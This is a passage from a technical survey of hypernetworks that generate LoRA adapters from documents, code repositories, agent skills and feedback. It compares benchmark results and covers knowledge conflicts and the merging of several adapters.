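On SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension on short Wikipedia passages, Doc-to-LoRA reached 82.5% of the base model's score with the passage in its prompt. LLMLingua-2, a prompt compression method, did about as well when it shortened the passage to 40% of its length. Doc-to-LoRA also beat ordinary context distillation when computing time was limited, and it produced an adapter in less than a second. It could still answer questions about documents longer than those used in training.

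Charakorn and colleagues also gave activations from a model that processes images to the hypernetwork. The language model could then classify the images using only the generated weights, although it had never received an image.

SHINE learned from more varied data than Doc-to-LoRA. Liu and colleagues first trained it on 6 billion tokens of text, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about a context that wasn't in the prompt. *Latent Merger* reports results for both systems on questions about passages left out of the prompt. On SQuAD, the answers had a word-overlap score of 66.8 out of 100 with Doc-to-LoRA and 56.8 with SHINE. On MS MARCO, a set of questions from a search engine, the scores were 42.2 and 38.1. SHINE scored lower even though its base model was larger (8 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for Doc-to-LoRA), but the two hypernetworks also differ in training data, so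 the comparison doesn't settle which design is better.

### Code repositories old and new

*Code2LoRA* (Hotsko, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most carefully graded test of unseen contexts for language models. The context is a whole Python repository, and the task is to complete an assertion, a line in a test file that states what value a piece of code should produce. The right answer often depends on functions and conventions defined elsewhere in the repository.

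A frozen encoder turns each file into a vector. The weighted average of these vectors and their entrywise maximum together form an embedding of 2,048 numbers. The hypernetwork maps this embedding to about 660,000 LoRA weights, which all 28 layers of the base model share. Nearly all of the hypernetwork's 340 million parameters are in its output heads.

Training used 409 repositories. One test used new assertions from these repositories, and another used 52 repositories absent from training. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

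| Method | Known repositories | Unseen repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.8 | 45.7 |
| Base model with retrieved code in the prompt | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| One LoRA for all repositories | 50.4 | 47.4 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 55.9 | 51.4 |
| The same, with retrieved code in the prompt | 56.8 | 54.1 |
| A separate LoRA for each repository | 64.0 | – |
| Text-to-LoRA | 46.7 | 45.8 |
| Code2LoRA | 66.2 | 63.8 |

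Code2LoRA scored only 2.4 points lower on unseen repositories than on known ones, while full fine-tuning scored 4.5 points lower. The base model also dropped by 1.1 points, which suggests that the unseen repositories were slightly harder. On known repositories, Code2LoRA did slightly better than separate adapters, perhaps because each adapter had only about 97 training assertions on average, while the hypernetwork could learn from all 409 repositories. The Text-to-LoRA design, which works from a short description, gained almost nothing over the base model.

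The 52 test repositories had at least 300 stars on GitHub and existed before April 2025, so the base model, released in 2024, could have trained on some of them. Hotsko and colleagues therefore collected another 92 repositories created after the cutoff, and they report that the gains over the baselines persisted on these. The 300-star minimum didn't apply to the newer repositories, so they may differ from the training set in quality as well as age.

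In a second set of tests, the assertions came from successive changes to each repository's code, so an adapter generated from one snapshot went out of date. A version of Code2LoRA with a recurrent network, which updates the adapter after every change, answered 60.3% correctly on unseen repositories. That was 5.2 points more than a single shared LoRA, whereas the lead in the snapshot test was 16.4 points.

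### Written skills and lost detail

Agents built on language models often use skills, which are written procedures for a type of task. A skill changes how the model behaves, as a task description does, but it also contains details, such as a command or the order of steps, that must be preserved exactly.

*LatentSkill* (2026) uses SHINE's architecture to turn skills into adapters. Its hypernetwork first learned to reproduce and complete about 171,000 skill documents, and was then trained on records of a stronger model solving tasks. The table shows success rates in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, for rooms that appeared in training and for new rooms.

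| Method | Skill text in the prompt | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Base model with the skill | Yes | 52.9% | 56.0% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | Yes | 53.6% | 51.5% |
| A separate LoRA for each skill | No | 45.7% | 50.0% |
| Text-to-LoRA | No | 50.7% | 47.8% |
| SHINE | No | 59.3% | 61.2% |
| LatentSkill | No | 74.3% | 69.4% |

The fine-tuned models and the other two hypernetworks learned from the same records as LatentSkill, so extra training data from the stronger model doesn't explain its lead over them. The difference from SHINE probably comes from the additional training on skill documents. But the records covered only five household skills, and the test seems to use the same ones. If so, a new room is new data within a familiar context, and the result doesn't show how well LatentSkill generalises to unseen skills.

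*Parametric Skills* tested whether the adapted model could write out the text of skills held out of training. SHINE's general training didn't preserve the skills' content faithfully. One reason is that the usual loss averages over all tokens. In a 1,000-token skill, a 20-token command contributes 2% of the loss, so a hypernetwork can reproduce the text well on average and still get the command wrong.

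The remedy in *Parametric Skills* is a second loss that averages separately over code, procedural steps and instructions. Suppose each of the two losses has a weight of one half, the three categories count equally, and the command is the only code in the document. The command's share then rises to

½ × 0.02 + ½ × ⅓ ≈ 0.18

or 18% of the total. Training with this loss on skill documents improved the reconstruction of held-out skills for all three base models tested, including their code, steps and instructions.

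After further training on examples of skills in use, the generated adapters scored 18 to 66 points higher in ALFWorld than the same skills placed in the prompt. The largest gain is partly due to a weak baseline, because that base model did worse with the skill in its prompt than without it. On SkillEval, which has longer agent tasks, the gains were 6.4, 0.04 and 2.2 points.

*vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to feedback. When an agent fails, a supervising model describes what went wrong, and a hypernetwork turns the description into an adapter for the next attempt. Compared with Reflexion, which puts such feedback in the prompt, the agent's success rate was 13.9 points higher in ALFWorld and 18.2 points higher on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The hypernetwork was trained on successful attempts that used feedback, whereas Reflexion involves no training,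 so the gain reflects this training as well as moving the feedback from the prompt to the weights.

### When a document contradicts the base model

Cheng, Shi and Li (2026), in *The Override Gap*, found that adapters from systems such as Doc-to-LoRA often fail when a document contradicts what the base model has learned, for example when it names a company's new chief executive and the model still favours the old one. Accuracy fell to 46.4% for the facts most deeply embedded in the base model.

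Cheng and colleagues explain the failure by comparing two margins: how strongly the base model favours the old answer, and how far the adapter shifts the preference towards the new one. The model gives the new answer only if the adapter's margin is larger. For example, an adapter with a margin of 5 overrides a base-model margin of 3 but not one of 8. They found that the adapter's margin is about the same for every document, while the base model's margin grows with how often the fact occurred in its training data. The adapters already changed the right layers, but in the failing cases the change was too small. The researchers' remedy is to strengthen the adapter selectively.

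Zheng, Hu and colleagues (*Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, 2026) added the prompt as a third source of information. They collected 3,268 questions that SHINE's base model answered correctly, then put one false answer in the prompt and a different false answer in the text from which SHINE generated the adapter. The table shows which source the model followed and the base model's original confidence, measured as the average probability it gave to the start of the correct answer.

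| Source of the final answer | Share of questions | Original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 57.10% | 0.842 |
| Generated weights | 27.20% | 0.885 |
| Base model | 8.75% | 0.962 |
| None of these | 6.95% | 0.894 |

The model kept its original answer mainly when it had been very confident, which agrees with Cheng and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues then swapped the two false statements between the prompt and the generated weights, to test whether the model had followed the prompt because of where the statement appeared or what it said. Where the statement appeared mattered more, since the model followed the prompt again on 70.7% of the questions where it had done so before the swap. The pattern was weaker for questions on which it had followed the generated weights. It followed them again on 46.3% of these and switched to the prompt on 40.3%.

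Zheng and colleagues could also directly change which source the model favoured. They measured how a conflicting fact from the generated adapter or the prompt shifted the model's internal state just before it answered, and kept the part of each shift perpendicular to the original state. Adding the average shift for the adapter made the model favour the adapter's answer on new questions, and adding the average shift for the prompt had the opposite effect.

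A harder problem is answering questions that require facts from several sources, even when those sources don't conflict. For instance, the adapter might contain the town where an invented person was born, while the base model's weights contain the country that town is in. The model has to combine the two facts to name the person's country of birth. Zheng and colleagues built 4,800 questions that required chaining two or three facts and found that the model could not reliably combine facts from different sources. The main difficulty was combining facts in the generated weights with facts from the base model or the prompt. So a model that answers direct questions about a document may still be unable to reason with what the document says.

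### Merging the adapters of several documents

An assistant that receives new documents every day would accumulate thousands of adapters. *Latent Merger* examines whether one adapter can hold the contents of several documents, which depends on how much the documents' separate adapters have in common.

The study generated an adapter for each of 500 SQuAD passages and joined each adapter's weight changes into one vector. It measured the length of each vector, the cosine similarity between pairs, and the share of the total squared length along a single direction. For comparison, it fine-tuned separate adapters on the same passages, either to predict the text or to answer questions about it.

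| Adapters | Average length | Average cosine similarity | Share along one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 30.2 | 0.144 | 15.5% |
| SHINE | 209.4 | 0.888 | 88.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 3.5 to 8.5 | 0.001 to 0.025 | 0.2% to 2.6% |

A cosine similarity of 0.888 means that about 89% of a typical SHINE adapter's squared length comes from a component shared by all documents. The part specific to one document is about a third as long as the whole adapter (√0.112 ≈ 0.33).

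Write each adapter as a shared part s plus a specific part d. Adding N adapters gives

Ns + d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N

so the shared part becomes N times too large. Ten SHINE adapters of equal length add up to a change about 9.5 times as long as one of them. Dividing the sum by N restores the shared part but leaves each document's own part at 1/N of its strength. With ten documents, every fact has a tenth of its original effect.

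*Latent Merger* instead combines the documents inside the hypernetwork, before its last stage converts the internal representation into LoRA matrices. The simplest version averages the documents' representations. The full method adds a correction from a small transformer that processes all the documents as a set, so their order has no effect. Training updates only this transformer, using the separate adapters as teachers. The result is a single adapter of the original rank.

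The table shows word-overlap scores for questions about SQuAD passages. With a separate adapter for each document, Doc-to-LoRA scores 66.8 and SHINE scores 56.8. The average of the weights is compressed back to the original rank.

| Merging method | Doc-to-LoRA: 2, 5, 10 documents | SHINE: 2, 5, 10 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights | 30.9, 22.9, 0.6 | 12.2, 0.0, 0.0 |
| Average of the weights | 48.5, 22.0, 15.5 | 44.6, 29.3, 23.6 |
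| Average of the internal representations | 47.6, 25.2, 18.6 | 45.4, 30.6, 23.5 |
| Latent Merger | 50.7, 29.8, 21.0 | 50.2, 39.8, 30.2 |

As expected, performance collapses when adapters are summed, even for Doc-to-LoRA, which normally adds up the adapters for a document's chunks. It was evidently trained to combine chunks from one document at a time, not ten unrelated passages. Averaging inside the hypernetwork without the learned correction is hardly better than averaging the weights, so most of the improvement comes from that correction.

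The correction was trained on two to five documents and still helped with ten. Even with it, SHINE's score with ten documents is about half its score with one, and Doc-to-LoRA's is less than a third. Some of the remaining score may come from questions that the base model can answer without any document. On questions that require facts from two documents, a merger trained on SQuAD was no better than the simple average, at 36% correct. Training on a mixture that included such questions raised its accuracy to 42%. The study didn't test documents that contradict each other.

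Another way to avoid repeating the shared part is to generate it separately. *Internalizer* (2026) has one set of queries for the part of the adapter that depends on the context and another for the part that doesn't. Most of its hypernetwork is independent of the base model, so moving it to a new model requires only new input and output layers. Wen and colleagues avoid merging within a task by keeping the most recent feedback as text and generating a new adapter from all of that text after each failure. This works only while the combined text is short enough for the hypernetwork.

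### Combining skills and instructions

The same arithmetic applies to skills. Suppose one skill consists of general rules for searching a house plus instructions for heating food, and another consists of the same rules plus instructions for cleaning. Adding their adapters counts the rules twice, which *LatentSkill* warns can exaggerate the shared behaviour. It therefore generates a separate adapter for each component and adds the one for the rules only once. Adding adapters worked when the skills divided into matching components in this way, so someone has to identify the components first. This requirement is a practical version of the assumption in Schug and colleagues' theory that the weights for a combination are a sum of modules.

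A hypernetwork can also receive the whole combined instruction and generate a single adapter. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Adapter Generation for Compositional Generalization in Large Audio Language Models*, tested this on models that answer questions about recordings. A model that had learned to recognise a speaker's gender, and to compare two recordings by pitch or duration, might be asked to compare the genders of two speakers for the first time. Other test instructions asked it to pick a recording by one property and report another, such as the language of the person who speaks for longer.

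A check made with help from a language model measured how well the 4.5 million training examples covered the 29 test tasks. For 18 tasks, no training example had exactly the same form; 4 tasks had between 1 and 1,000 such examples, and 7 had more than 1,000. When a match required only the same abilities and general structure, 7 tasks had none. The individual abilities were well represented in the training data or already present in the base model, so most of the tasks test whether abilities can be recombined.

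Guo and colleagues compared an ordinary LoRA, the original Text-to-LoRA design and a new design. The original design compresses the instruction into one vector, which may blur the distinction between the property that selects the recording and the property the model should report. In the new design, a transformer processes all the words of the instruction together with one query for each matrix that needs an adapter, so each query can draw on individual words.

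The new design outperformed both alternatives on each of two base models, and its advantage was larger on tasks whose structure was absent from training. A LoRA with 20 times the rank, and about as many trainable parameters as the hypernetwork, still did worse. Generating weights from the instruction helped even though the instruction was also in the base model's prompt in every case.
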